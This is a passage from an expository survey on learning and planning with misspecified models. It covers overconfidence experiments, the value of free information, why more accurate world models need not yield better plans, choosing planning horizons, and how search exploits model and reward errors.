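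A year later they repeated the experiment with 155 other men, whose scores depended on a stranger's rank instead of their own. Men who overrated the stranger still erred, but their last guess was about 1.1 points closer to the hidden number than that of men who had overrated themselves. They were also more willing to lower their estimate, and 27% ended with an accurate view of the stranger's rank. Men who underrated themselves, for whom the correction was good news, corrected their estimate more readily than men who underrated the stranger. Self-esteem therefore seems to strengthen the error but isn't necessary for it.

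An investment experiment found less support for the self-defeating part of the theory. In *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, Özyılmaz (2023) had 128 people choose how much to invest in a project of unknown quality, with feedback covering 1,000 periods. Profit depended on the investment, the project's quality and the participant's rank on an intelligence test, and the best investment was equal to the quality. An on-screen report calculated the best estimate of quality for each rank the participant might have. Özyılmaz counted people as overconfident only if they gave zero probability to their true rank and every rank below it. A third of the participants were overconfident by this definition, which makes their models misspecified in the strict sense.

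Over the second half of the experiment, these 42 people invested about 10 points less, relative to the best amount, than participants whose models allowed for the truth. So they became too pessimistic about their projects. But they did no worse when the feedback came from their own investments than when it came from a fixed investment of 100, although the theory predicts they would.

The test may have been too small to show the difference. Someone with an ability score of 40 who is sure it is 80, and whose project has a quality of 50, should in the long run invest about 39 if the feedback comes from the fixed investment and 32 if it comes from their own. A gap of 7 points is hard to detect with about 21 overconfident people in each group. Özyılmaz suggests another explanation, that people learned more about themselves when their own choices produced the feedback. By the end, 22% of the overconfident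 participants gave some probability to their true rank. This shift seemed larger in the group whose own choices produced the feedback, but the difference could be due to chance. A real difference would make sense, since varying the investment lets someone tell low ability from a poor project.

### Switching to a better model

These revisions of self-image suggest a more hopeful view, in which an agent can drop its model when a rival predicts better. In Ba's theory, the agent learns and acts using one model and keeps a rival in reserve. After each result, it compares how probable the whole record is under each model, averaging over the model's possible settings, weighted by their initial probabilities. It switches when the record is more probable under the rival by a factor above some threshold. The threshold could represent stubbornness or the effort of learning to think differently.

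This rescues the bettor who allowed only for chances of 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose the bettor thought both equally likely at first, the rival model puts the chance of heads at 0.1, and the threshold is 20. Twenty tosses with two heads are about 20.3 times as probable under the rival, which is just enough for the bettor to switch and stop betting. The rival needn't be correct. A model allowing for chances of 0.29 and 0.49 is almost as wrong, but it would typically pass the threshold after about 320 tosses. Ba proves more generally that if a wrong model can't persist against every rival, there is always a rival only slightly different from it that the agent won't permanently reject.

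An agent won't switch away from a wrong model that predicts as well as the true one. Ba gives the example of a worker whose average output is (effort + ability) × return, and whose payoff is output minus half the effort squared. The worker's ability is actually 1 and the return is 2, so the best effort is 2. But the worker believes their ability is 3, and comes to think that the return is only 1 and the best effort is 1. At that effort, the worker's model predicts an average output of (1 + 3) × 1 = 4, which matches the actual average of (1 + 1) × 2 = 4. A colleague may suggest the correct model, but it predicts the same output at this effort. The worker keeps getting an average payoff of 3.5 a period instead of 4.

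Ba proves that a model can survive against every possible rival, including the true one, if and only if it allows an equilibrium where its predictions are exactly right for the actions the agent takes and where the agent's behavior has some chance of staying for good. For the model to survive this way, the agent must also start by giving the settings that support such equilibria a probability of at least 1 divided by the threshold, which is 5% for a threshold of 20 and 50% for a threshold of 2. Ba concludes that someone with a better model should propose it early, before the other person's beliefs harden.

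In a later version of the paper, Ba finds that overconfidence persists better against competing models than underconfidence does. This might help explain why overconfidence is common, without assuming that people enjoy thinking well of themselves. Ba also finds that a simple wrong model with entrenched beliefs can even be more durable than a correct but more complicated one.

People may compare models less fairly than Ba's agent does. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) gave people ample feedback on a problem in which many neglect the base rate, as the forager did with death caps. Errors tended to last longer when they came from a model that left out or misrepresented something important, because such models made people confident in their first answers and less inclined to engage with the feedback. In *Sticky Models*, Grass, Schirmer and Siemers (2025) revealed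 the relevant variables to people gradually, and found that their final models were still influenced by those they had formed from the first few variables.

*Which Misspecifications Persist* considers generations of agents who learn from their predecessors' data, where models that lead to better actions become more common. A model that fits the data better can die out if it leads to worse choices. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) studies an agent that hedges against the possibility that all of its models are wrong, and worries less about this when a model has been fitting well. Its behavior can cycle, because good predictions make it more trusting and bad ones make it cautious again.

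A different action would help Ba's worker correct their model, but more data from the same action wouldn't. At an effort of 2, the worker's model predicts an output of 5 and the correct model predicts 6. With the noise in Ba's example, about six periods at that effort would typically favor the correct model by 20 to 1. The worker would earn 0.5 more in each of those periods, but their model predicts that they would earn 0.5 less.

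## Does a more accurate model always lead to better results?

Ba's worker would earn 4 a period with the correct model instead of 3.5 with the false one. But an agent can do worse after learning something new or correcting one of its mistakes if its model is still partly wrong.

### Is free information always worth having?

The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers an agent's expected value. Suppose the evidence will turn out to be one of several results. P(*k*) is the probability of result *k*, and V(*a*, *k*) is the expected value of action *a* once the agent has seen that result. An agent who chooses without looking must take the same action whatever the result would have been, so the most it can expect is

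the maximum over *a* of Σ P(*k*) × V(*a*, *k*).

An agent who looks first can choose a different action for each result, so it expects

Σ P(*k*) × the maximum over *a* of V(*a*, *k*).

Looking before acting can't lower the agent's expected value, because after every result the agent could still take the action it would have taken without looking. Looking raises the expected value if some possible result would make another action strictly better.

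Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, finds the idea in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. He also sets out what Good's proof assumes. Gathering evidence must not change the situation, as it does in a comedy film when Costello tests a match he has to keep dry by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly and then choose the best action. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds the case of a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and would spoil the novel by looking up the villain first. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem also does not carry over to agents with imprecise probabilities.

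Even when the theorem's assumptions hold, its proof uses only the agent's own probabilities. The theorem therefore implies that the agent should expect to gain by looking, but the agent may not gain on average.

Suppose an agent knows that a state has a 60% chance of being G, and a correct bet on whether it is G pays 1. The agent can also use a free test that it believes is right 80% of the time, but whose result is actually a fair coin toss. Under the agent's model, a positive result raises the probability of G to 86% and a negative one lowers it to 27%, so the agent bets on G after a positive result and against G after a negative one.

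| | Bet on G without the test | Follow the test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value by the agent's model | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| True expected value | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The test leads the agent to bet on G half the time and against G the other half. Bets on G win 60% of the time, and bets against G win 40% of the time. The agent expects to gain 0.2 by using the test but loses 0.1 instead.

Overrating the test isn't always harmful. If the test were actually right 65% of the time, the agent would still gain 0.05 by following it, though less than it expected. The mistake makes the agent worse off only if the test's believed and actual accuracy fall on opposite sides of 60%, where the best action changes.

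### Why better predictions may not improve choices

Measures of predictive accuracy usually count every error, whether or not it affects a choice. Suppose three crops would yield 100, 104 and 102 tons. A farmer who overestimates every harvest by 20 tons still plants the second crop, which is the best. A neighbor who forecasts 100, 102 and 103 tons is never off by more than 2 tons, but plants the third crop and harvests 2 tons less than the farmer.

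The earlier guarantee limited an agent's shortfall to 2*e*, where *e* is its largest error. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) tightens this kind of bound. Adding the same amount to every forecast, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which option ranks first. The shortfall is therefore at most twice the largest error that remains after shifting and rescaling the forecasts to bring them as close to the truth as possible. No error remains for the farmer, and about 1.3 tons remains for the neighbor, whose shortfall is therefore at most about 2.7 tons.

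In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns to predict its surroundings and plans with those predictions. Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credits Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) and Joseph and colleagues (2013) with pointing out that the model with the most accurate one-step predictions isn't necessarily the best for planning.

Talvitie's example is a video game in which a spaceship fires at targets with moving bullseyes. The model's only input is the current image, which doesn't reveal which way a bullseye in the middle is moving. The model with the lowest possible one-step error therefore sometimes predicts an image that could never occur in the game. When the program uses that image as the input for the next prediction, the errors spread until whole targets disappear. Another model makes the same errors on real images but gives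 sensible predictions from the flawed images it produces, which makes it useful for planning.

Talvitie trained models on their own flawed predictions to produce this ability. The program then played well, whereas it failed with standard training. When the bullseyes stayed still, which made a perfect model possible, standard training worked better.

### Judging models by the choices they lead to

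Recent experiments by Lu and colleagues measured the choice of plan directly. They studied models that predict, in compressed form, what a camera would show after a simulated agent carried out a plan. For each situation, they ran a fixed set of 128 candidate plans in a simulator and compared the plan a model ranked first with the plan that did best. Further training reduced prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, but clearly improved the choice of plan in only 7.

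In two of the combinations, the error fell by 23%. On a pushing task, this closed half of the gap between the original model's choices and choices based on the true outcomes. On a task with a cube, the same reduction changed 80% of the choices, but only 13% improved and 16% got worse. Across all 18 combinations, improvements in choice correlated more strongly with reductions in the decision-relevant part of the error (a rank correlation of 0.82) than with reductions in total error (0.61).

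Lu and colleagues also improved choices without making any single model more accurate. They averaged the scores of three separately trained models, with a penalty where the models disagreed. This method chose better than a single model in 12 of the 18 combinations. Averaging reduces errors peculiar to one model, but not those that all three share.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, controlled where a model's errors fell. Their simulated agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Twelve numbers described the state, but six, such as the position of a wandering object, were irrelevant to the task. One model had noise only in the irrelevant numbers, and another had most of its noise in the relevant ones. Their total errors differed by 1%, but the agent reached the goal 97% of the time with the first model and 37% of the time with the second.

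Which errors matter depends on the task. In a second version of the task, a color that had been irrelevant now indicated which of two goals was safe. A model with noise in the color succeeded 97% of the time on the original task but only 82% on the new one. A model with similar total error in a number that stayed irrelevant still succeeded 97% of the time.

A model can also fail because of a single omission that its average error doesn't reveal. Wang and colleagues trained a model on random movements, which rarely included picking up the key to the door. The model never learned that picking up the key leaves the agent carrying it, so it predicted that every plan that led through the door would fail. The agent never reached the goal, although the model's total error was similar to that of models that succeeded 97% of the time.

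Training a model only on what matters can still give poor results. A model trained on just the six relevant numbers had the lowest error on those numbers of any learned model, but it succeeded only 4% of the time because its predictions drifted away from anything in its training data. Across the seven learned models, neither total error nor error on the relevant numbers reliably predicted success. Wang and colleagues also failed to estimate from data which numbers were relevant. They knew only because they had designed the grid, and an agent with an incomplete model doesn't have that knowledge.

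Realistic-looking predictions also seem to be a poor guide to choosing actions. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that generate actions together with video of their likely results. Choosing actions by the video's visual quality or physical consistency achieved little of the improvement possible with better choices.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of one model and finds that the more accurate versions planned better at short horizons. At a longer horizon, the two most accurate versions did worse than choosing actions at random. In one test they succeeded 14% and 26% of the time, compared with 80% for the least accurate version. The versions also differed in how much of the past they used as input, so accuracy may not be the reason for these differences.

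### How correcting one mistake can make things worse

Two errors can cancel, as they did for the manager choosing how hard to work, and correcting only one of them can then make the result worse. If a consultant convinces this manager of the team's real talent but the manager still overestimates their own ability, the manager will overestimate the sum of ability and talent and choose the wrong level of effort.

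Similar trouble can arise in weighing evidence. In *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021) call one bias more harmful than another if it gives a lower true expected payoff in every decision problem. In one of their examples, people learn about their own ability. An experiment they cite estimated that people give good news 0.27 of the weight it deserves and bad news 0.17.

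Suppose each piece of news is right 80% of the time. Good news should then multiply the odds of high ability by 4, and bad news should divide them by 4. With the estimated weights, people multiply the odds by about 1.45 after good news and divide them by about 1.27 after bad news. A person of low ability who receives 100 pieces of news will typically get 20 good and 80 bad. The table gives the resulting evidence as the equivalent number of pieces of news at full weight.

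| Weight on good news | Weight on bad news | Net evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 for low ability | correct |
| 0.27 | 0.17 | 8.2 for low ability | correct |
| 1 | 0.17 | 6.4 for high ability | wrong |

Someone who learns to weigh good news about their ability properly but keeps discounting bad news will become more and more certain of an ability they don't have. This partial correction would do no harm on average in any decision problem after a single piece of news, but the effect of the imbalance accumulates as more news arrives. Frick and colleagues prove that, given enough evidence, discounting all news equally, however heavily, does less harm than discounting it even slightly unequally. They also find that withholding detail can help an agent that misreads evidence, but never one that reads it correctly.

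Even adding the truth to the possibilities an agent considers can make its choices worse for a time. Suppose good projects succeed in 70% of trials and bad ones in 30%, and half of all projects are good. One agent gives equal probability to the true rates and to rates of 80% and 45%. Another is wrongly certain that the rates are 75% and 35%. Now suppose a good project succeeds in only 57 of 100 trials. The agent with the wrong rates concludes that the project is good, at odds of about 10 to 1. The agent who allows for the truth concludes that it is bad, at about 2.4 to 1, because 57% is closer to 45% than to 70%. Both will eventually identify the project correctly, but the agent who allows for the truth will tend to make more mistakes before then. Frick and colleagues use a case of this kind to show that a correct but uncertain model can be worse than a wrong one in every nontrivial decision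 problem, once the agent has seen enough evidence.

Talvitie found a related problem when training a single model on long sequences of its own predictions. If the model's flawed image has lost a target that the next real image contains, the correction teaches the model that targets can appear where there were none. That causes larger errors, which lead to worse corrections. The program's play deteriorated even in the game with fixed bullseyes, where a perfect model was possible.

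### When a false model pays

When other agents respond to how an agent behaves, a false model can lead to better results for that agent than even a fully correct one. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) illustrates this with two firms that sell the same product and choose their quantities at the same time. Suppose the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total quantity, because every extra unit lowers the price by 1. If both firms know this, each produces 4 units and earns 4 × (12 − 8) = 16.

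Now suppose firm B is certain that an extra unit lowers the price by only 0.5, while firm A has the correct model and knows how B behaves. B produces 6 units because it underestimates how much its output lowers the price, and A's best response is to produce 3. The profit per unit is 12 − 9 = 3, so B earns 18 and A earns 9.

B can't detect the mistake from experience. B sees a profit of 3 per unit at a total quantity of 9, and concludes that the profit per unit is 7.5 minus half the total quantity. This formula is correct at 9, and under it B's best response to A's 3 is 6, so B's belief is stable.

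B's true best response to A's 3 units is 4.5 units, which would earn B 20.25 if A kept producing 3. But if B learned the truth, A would expect B to cut back and would produce more, and each firm would end up producing 4 units and earning a profit of 16. B gains from the false belief because it makes B's high output predictable, which leads A to produce less.

If both firms hold the false belief, each produces 4.8 units and earns about 11.5. The table shows B's profit in all four cases.

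| | A has the correct model | A has the false model |
|---|---|---|
| B has the correct model | 16 | 9 |
| B has the false model | 18 | 11.5 |

A and B are each better off with the false model, whichever model the other has. But each earns less when both have it than when neither does.

The error also has to be the right size and in the right direction. If B thought an extra unit lowered the price by only 0.25, it would produce 8 units and earn 16 again. If it overestimated the effect on the price, it would earn less than 16. B must also rule out the true effect, because if it allowed for a range of effects that included the true one, it could learn the correct value and lose its advantage.

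He and Libgober assume that firms can tell which kind of rival they face. If they couldn't, a firm with the false model would face the same mix of rival quantities as a firm with the correct one. The firm with the correct model would choose the best response to that mix, so the firm with the false model couldn't earn more.

A false model can also harm someone other than the agent who holds it, as it did firm A. Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, study an employer who can base a worker's pay only on results. They show that even a slight error in the worker's beliefs about how actions affect results can greatly reduce what the employer earns from the best possible contract.

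A farmer deciding what to plant can't gain from a false belief the way B does, because the weather doesn't respond to the farmer's beliefs and insects respond only to what the farmer does. So each action has the same true expected value T(*a*) whatever model led the farmer to choose it. A farmer who knows these values will choose the action with the highest one, and a false model can't lead to a better action.

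This argument requires that nothing in the situation depends on what the agent knows or how it decides. Schwarz describes a psychologist who puts $1 in whichever of two boxes she predicts a person would pick if they had no evidence about where the money is. A person who picks without evidence can expect $1. If they first read a note that has a 90% chance of naming the right box, they will follow it and can expect only $0.90.

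## How far ahead should an agent plan when its model contains errors?

A farmer who plans several seasons ahead has to predict each season from the one before, so a small error in the model can grow into a large error in the forecast. An agent can therefore sometimes do better in the long run by planning as if only the near future mattered.

Researchers usually study this question with a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. The state and action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state, regardless of what happened earlier. A policy specifies an action for every state. Its value is the expected sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay. If no reward exceeds 1, the value can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9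 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is also a rough measure of the planning horizon in steps.

### How small errors build up over a plan

A bound usually called the simulation lemma limits the difference between a policy's value under the model and its true value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let *r* be the model's largest error about an expected reward, and *p* the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states. The difference in value is then at most

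*r*/(1 − γ) + γ*p*/(1 − γ)².

Errors in predicted rewards add up in proportion to the planning horizon. Errors in predicting the next state can grow with the square of the horizon, because a wrong state prediction at one step can make the predicted reward wrong at every later step. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same growth rates for undiscounted plans of a fixed length, provided that the model doesn't magnify small differences between states.

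The lemma overstates the damage over long horizons. It adds another *p* of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how far the two forecasts still agree, which is at least (1 − *p*)^*t* after *t* steps. This gives the lowest bound possible:

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − *r*)/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

The table applies both bounds to a model that has every reward right but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step.

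| Discount factor | Greatest possible value | Error by the simulation lemma | Error by the tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

An example with two states, adapted from Lobel and Parr's proof, reaches the tight bound on the error in expected value. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step in the first state and nothing in the second. It starts in the first state, and at each step it has a 1% chance of moving to the second permanently. If the agent's model leaves out that chance, the agent expects a total discounted reward of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, but the true expected value is about 50. This error is about sixty times as large as the error at a discount factor of 0.9, where the horizon is a tenth as long.

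An agent that picks the best policy according to its model can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the error, for the same reason as the 2*e* limit in the earlier guarantee. In the table, this maximum shortfall is 1.65 out of 10 or 99.5 out of 100.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, reach the same doubled bound and consider whether the loss also grows the longer the agent runs. Their agents can rewrite their own decision rule at any time. If an agent has a slightly wrong model but always takes the best action by that model, the limit on its remaining loss is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. But an agent that has the right model and sometimes settles for an action worth up to ε less than the best can lose up to ε/γ^(*t*−1) after *t* steps, which grows until it equals everything the agent could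 gain. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this takes about 45 steps. The agent may accept a rewrite that leads to this total loss because, at the start, it discounts a loss that far in the future to about 1% of its size.

These are worst cases. The reassuring half of the result also assumes that the model's error stays within the same limit after every possible history, which isn't true of an agent that reaches situations its model leaves out.

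### Planning with one discount factor and judging with another

An agent needn't plan with the same discount factor that is used to judge its plans. The judging factor expresses how much the agent cares about the future and is a fixed part of the problem. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates it from the planning factor, which the agent can choose.

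Planning loss compares the policy that is best under the true model and the judging factor with the policy that looks best under the agent's estimated model and planning factor. Both policies run in the true environment, and the judging factor determines the value of each. The planning loss is the largest difference between these values from any starting state.

A simple case shows why a lower planning factor can help. An agent chooses once between two actions, and the first gives an immediate reward that is 0.12 higher. Either action may lead to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or a bad state, which gives none. The agent knows the rewards but has to use 20 trials of each action to estimate its chance of leading to the good state.

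| Planning factor | Wrong choice if both actions reach the good state 50% of the time | Wrong choice if the first reaches it 30% of the time and the second 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 0.6% |

When the two actions have the same prospects, the agent should take the first, which is worth 0.12 more. But with a planning factor of 0.9, a single extra success in the trials adds 0.45 to an action's estimated value, so chance differences in the data usually determine which action it chooses. With a factor of 0.5, the agent wrongly chooses the second action only if that action has at least three more successes than the first. When the prospects differ, an agent that ignores them always chooses wrongly. If the judging factor is 0.9, that mistake loses 3.48 in value, compared with 0.12 for choosing the second action when the prospects are the same.

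### Why a longer horizon makes it easier to fit noise

Jiang and colleagues compare planning to fitting a curve. A curve flexible enough to pass through every data point also fits the noise, and a long horizon gives a planner similar flexibility. For fixed states, actions and known rewards, they consider the set of policies that are optimal for at least one choice of transition probabilities. They prove that raising the planning discount factor, which lengthens the horizon, never removes a policy from this set and can add new ones.

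With a planning factor of zero, the set contains only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state, if there are no ties. With *S* states and *A* actions, there are *A*^*S* possible policies. When the factor is close enough to 1, the set contains at least *A*^(*S*−2) of them, unless the highest immediate reward is the same in every state. For 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of 1,024 policies.

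The set never shrinks as the planning factor rises, because a policy that is optimal for a lower factor is also optimal for a higher one in a slower version of the same world. For example, suppose a policy is optimal for a factor of 0.5, and the world is then slowed so that the state stays the same eight times in nine and otherwise moves as before. A planner with a factor of 0.9 ranks all policies in the slower world exactly as a planner with a factor of 0.5 ranks them in the original, so the same policy is optimal for both.

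The theorem leads to a bound on planning loss. Let *g* be the judging factor, γ the planning factor, *n* the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state, and *N* the number of policies in the set. If rewards are between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the planning loss is at most

[1/(1 − *g*) − 1/(1 − γ)] + 2/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(2*SAN*/δ) / 2*n*).

The first part is the loss from neglecting later rewards, which falls to zero as the planning factor rises to the judging factor. The second part is the loss from relying on estimates, which rises with the planning factor and falls as data accumulate.

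The next table gives the bound for 10 states, 2 actions, 20 samples of each action in each state, a judging factor of 0.99 and δ = 0.05. The ranges allow for any *N* from 1 to 1,024.

| Planning factor | Neglecting later rewards | Relying on estimates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.8 | 99.8 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 3.3–4.7 | 101–103 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 82–117 | 172–207 |
| 0.99 | 0 | over 8,000 | over 8,000 |

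No policy can lose more than 100 in this problem, and the bound exceeds 100 at all but the very shortest horizons. The bound is lowest at a planning factor of zero, and the agent would need more than 5,000 samples of each action in each state to move that lowest point to 0.9. The bound therefore explains the direction of the trade-off but not its size.

### What happened in a thousand random problems

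Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions, where each action could lead to five of the states. They judged policies using a discount factor of 0.99 and varied the factor used for planning. In one test, the agent knew the rewards and had sampled each action in each state 2, 5, 10 or 20 times. As the planning factor rose to 0.99, the chosen policy performed better and better according to the estimated model. In the true environment, its performance improved at first but then got worse. The best planning factor was higher when the agent had more data.

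An agent that looked only at its own forecasts would therefore always conclude that it should plan further ahead.

In a second test, the agent also had to estimate the rewards, and its data came from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions each. The best planning factor, averaged over all the problems and 1,000 datasets for each, rose with the amount of data but stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65. Those factors correspond to planning only two or three steps ahead, although the agent's results count over about a hundred steps. In the one problem for which Jiang and colleagues plot actual losses, the losses averaged less than 5, far below the bound.

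Random problems of this kind probably favor short horizons, because each action can lead to any of half the states and its effects soon fade. The same pattern appeared, however, in a larger problem where the planner had an accurate model but could sample only a limited number of possible futures from it. An intermediate search depth was always best, and that depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

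An agent can choose the planning factor by testing different factors on data it has set aside. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, estimated a model from two of them, and used the third to evaluate the policy each factor produced. They rotated the parts and chose the factor with the best average. This came close to the best fixed factor for every amount of data, although a model estimated from a small test set gives somewhat biased values.

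Shortening the horizon is only one way to limit the policies a planner can choose from. Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession1 Solutions* notes that Arumugam and colleagues generalized the argument in 2018 to any restricted set of policies. A farmer who considers only a few planting schemes should gain similar protection against noise, but would miss any better scheme outside the list.

### How a problem's structure sets the best horizon

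How far ahead an agent should plan depends on the problem as well as the amount of data, since some problems offer little reward for looking ahead. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call the earlier bounds loose because they ignore this. They derive a new bound that depends on how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state, and on how much more valuable some states are than others. If the agent's actions don't affect where it ends up, or if every state is equally good, the agent loses nothing by considering only immediate rewards. This is true of a shop whose recommendation today has no effect on what customers want tomorrow.

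Planning further ahead also helps only up to a point. In any problem with finitely many states and actions, the best policy stops changing once the discount factor passes some threshold. Raising the discount factor further makes the planner more exposed to errors in its estimates, with no benefit.

Lefebvre and Durand studied how this threshold changes when the agent can't tell some states apart. They generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states, then merged the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 groups. The threshold tended to fall as the number of groups fell. With a single group, every state looks the same to the agent, and a planning factor of zero is enough. The benchmark is the best policy available to an agent that sees only the groups, so a short horizon helps the agent make good use of the information it has but doesn't recover the information lost by merging states.

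They also trained a program to balance a pole on a moving cart. With exact sensors, the highest planning factor they tried, 0.98, worked best. With a little noise in the sensors, lower factors could do better. With a lot of noise, the program failed at every factor.

### Errors that more data doesn't remove

Jiang and colleagues' theorem covers errors from scarce data. It assumes that the agent's samples come from the true environment and that its list of states is complete, so the estimated model would become correct with enough samples. More samples don't make a misspecified model correct, and a shorter horizon may not help either. In the earlier example of a government killing birds to save grain, the model is wrong about the next harvest, so a government with a planning factor of zero would still kill every bird. In the simulation lemma, this mistake is the reward error *r*, which remains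 in full at γ = 0.

Jiang and colleagues credit Petrik and Scherrer (2009) with first showing that a short horizon can reduce losses when a model's simplifications make it inaccurate. A shorter horizon can reduce the damage from a structural mistake if the false prediction concerns the distant future, but there is no general reason why false predictions should concern the distant future rather than the near future.

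The advice to plan further ahead as data accumulate can be harmful when the model is misspecified, because the agent would lengthen its plans as its sample grew while the model's structural error stayed the same. Testing on held-out data may not reveal this error if those data come from the same situations as the training data.

### Horizons that vary from state to state

A model may be accurate in some states and useless in others, so Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adjust how far ahead the agent plans according to its current state. Their program compares each predicted next state with the one that followed, and learns how much error tends to accumulate over one step, two steps and so on from each starting state. It then averages forecasts of different lengths, giving less weight to those that tend to accumulate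 more error.

An agent can learn how far ahead to plan in each place by checking its model's predictions against what happened. In one test, a program moved through a simulated building of four rooms, using a model that was perfect in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. The program learned to use almost no lookahead in the fourth room and longer forecasts elsewhere. It found good routes faster than a program with no model, while a program that always looked five steps ahead failed to learn. This method can detect structural errors as well as noisy estimates, but only in places the agent has visited.

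The results were weaker when the program had to learn its model along the way. Varying the horizon did not improve performance on four simulated control tasks until Xiao and colleagues also trained the model on only the half of the data it could predict best.

Short forecasts also lead to errors. A planner can simulate some number of steps with its model (a rollout) and then add a separate estimate of all later rewards. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes a dilemma in which longer rollouts accumulate errors from the model and shorter ones accumulate errors from the estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate has 95% of its full weight after a 5-step rollout, but only 8% after 256 steps.

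Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, found that long rollouts can work better than the short ones usually advised. They trained programs on fixed sets of recorded data without the customary penalties for unfamiliar actions. Short rollouts led to severe overestimates of reward, which rollouts of 64 to 512 steps limited. To limit the model's errors, the program ended a rollout wherever several separately trained models disagreed too much. The method was competitive with the leading cautious methods across 33 datasets and set new records on 7. The finding is compatible with that of Jiang and colleagues, because lengthening a rollout changes how the planner estimates later rewards, while raising the planning factor changes how much those rewards count.

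A planning horizon can also be too short when the model is perfect. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, had a simulated robot arm plan five steps ahead and choose the actions that brought it closest to a target. When the arm planned with the simulator itself, which makes no errors, it succeeded 92% of the time with the target 5 steps away but only 41% with the target 20 steps away. Getting closer in the short run isn't always progress, because the arm may have to move away from an object before it can grasp it. With the learned model, the arm succeeded 40% of the time at 20 steps, so the model's errors made almost no difference at that distance.

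### Planners that exploit a model's errors

The harm an error does depends on how many plans the agent compares as well as on how long they are. A planner that compares thousands of plans will tend to pick one whose value its model overestimates (the optimizer's curse again), and the more plans it compares, the more overestimated ones it can find.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested how longer searches affect plans by carrying out a planner's current plan after every round of its search. In each round, the planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and searches near those in the next round. On a task of moving through a door between two rooms, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout the first 30 rounds, but the true cost rose after round 11. All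 the plans covered the same number of steps, so the extra searching must have caused the decline.

They tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%. The predicted cost was about as low for the plans that failed as for those that succeeded, so it was no use for detecting failures.

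A different check worked better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the action that would lead from one predicted state to the next, then penalized plans whose actions didn't match. Success on the door task after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%. The failed plans on that task exploited position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images, and a model retrained on corrected labels reached 82%.

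The error can also be in the agent's estimate of how good an outcome is. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested simulated robots that had a perfect model of their surroundings but a reward estimate learned from comparisons of pairs of recordings, made by people or a program. In a plate-sliding task with 2,000 comparisons, harder search reduced the true return (the total reward actually received) from 977 to 319. In a running task, harder search reduced the true return from 480 to 262 with a learned reward, but raised it from 884 to 980 with the true reward. The learned rewards still agreed with 75–97% of the comparisons set aside for testing, so a good score on such a test didn't prevent harder search from reducing the true return.

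Bakshi and Bose also prove when a planner is guaranteed to gain from a search. They compare the standard deviations, across the candidate plans, of the estimated returns and of the errors in those estimates. If the errors vary at least as much as the estimates, no way of choosing among the plans guarantees a better result than picking one at random, because errors alone could account for all the apparent differences. If the errors vary less, the planner can guarantee some gain by spreading its choice over several high-scoring plans. Always taking the top plan gives a much weaker guarantee, which usually gets worse as the number of candidates grows.

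The problem is worse when the model comes from a fixed set of recorded data. Younger (2026) points out in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* that planners tend to find actions for which the model wrongly predicts large returns or complete safety. If those actions are missing from the data, no further experience can correct the predictions. Younger's planner, which steers simulated robots to goals without touching hazards, also needs an estimate of the rewards beyond the end of each plan. To limit the problem, Younger trained that estimate only on actions that appear in the data.

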